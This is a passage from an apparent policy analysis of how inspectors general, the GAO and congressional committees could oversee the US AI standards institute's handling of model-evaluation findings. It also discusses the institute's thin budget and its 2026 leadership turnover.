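An inspector general is a department's internal watchdog, with access to its records. The Commerce Department's inspector general could examine the institute, but would need help from the inspectors general at the NSA or the Energy Department to follow a finding into those agencies. The 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information set a precedent for a joint review by requiring inspectors general from the receiving agencies to report together to Congress every two years on how the sharing was working.

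The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, can study several departments in one review. It would be well suited to measuring delays across a year's findings. But its reviews often take about a year, and intelligence agencies have sometimes resisted giving it information, so it would be a poor choice for checking on an urgent case.

Congressional committees can act faster, by holding closed hearings and demanding documents. Their main weakness is that each oversees only part of the chain. The Senate Commerce Committee oversees NIST, for example, while the armed services and intelligence committees oversee the NSA. The majority also usually controls subpoenas, so Khanna could ask Lutnick for answers in August but could not compel him to answer.

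A committee can publish its conclusions without publishing the sensitive findings behind them. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report on Chinese AI models in November, with public findings and recommendations and a classified annex. A report on the institute could similarly publish how many findings the institute had passed on and the longest delay, and keep the models' names and abilities in an annex.

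### Whether the institute could keep up

If each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overhead, the institute's $10 million allocation would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. Those people have to test models, write guidance, negotiate with developers and deal with other agencies. Keeping a list of recipients would take little work, but calling each one a month later to find out what happened would take staff time the institute may not have.

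CAISI's leadership has also been unstable. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, was removed in April 2026 after four days as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Chris Fall then resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). Khanna's letter calls Fall's departure a resignation in one place and an ouster in another. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

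None of this proves that findings were lost or misdirected. The institute's staff kept producing assessments and guidance during the changes, and other agencies pay for their own specialists. But an acting director who also has to run all of NIST has less time to settle a dispute over access or press another agency for an answer. An overseer with time to check only a few findings could start with those that arrived around the two departures, in April and July.
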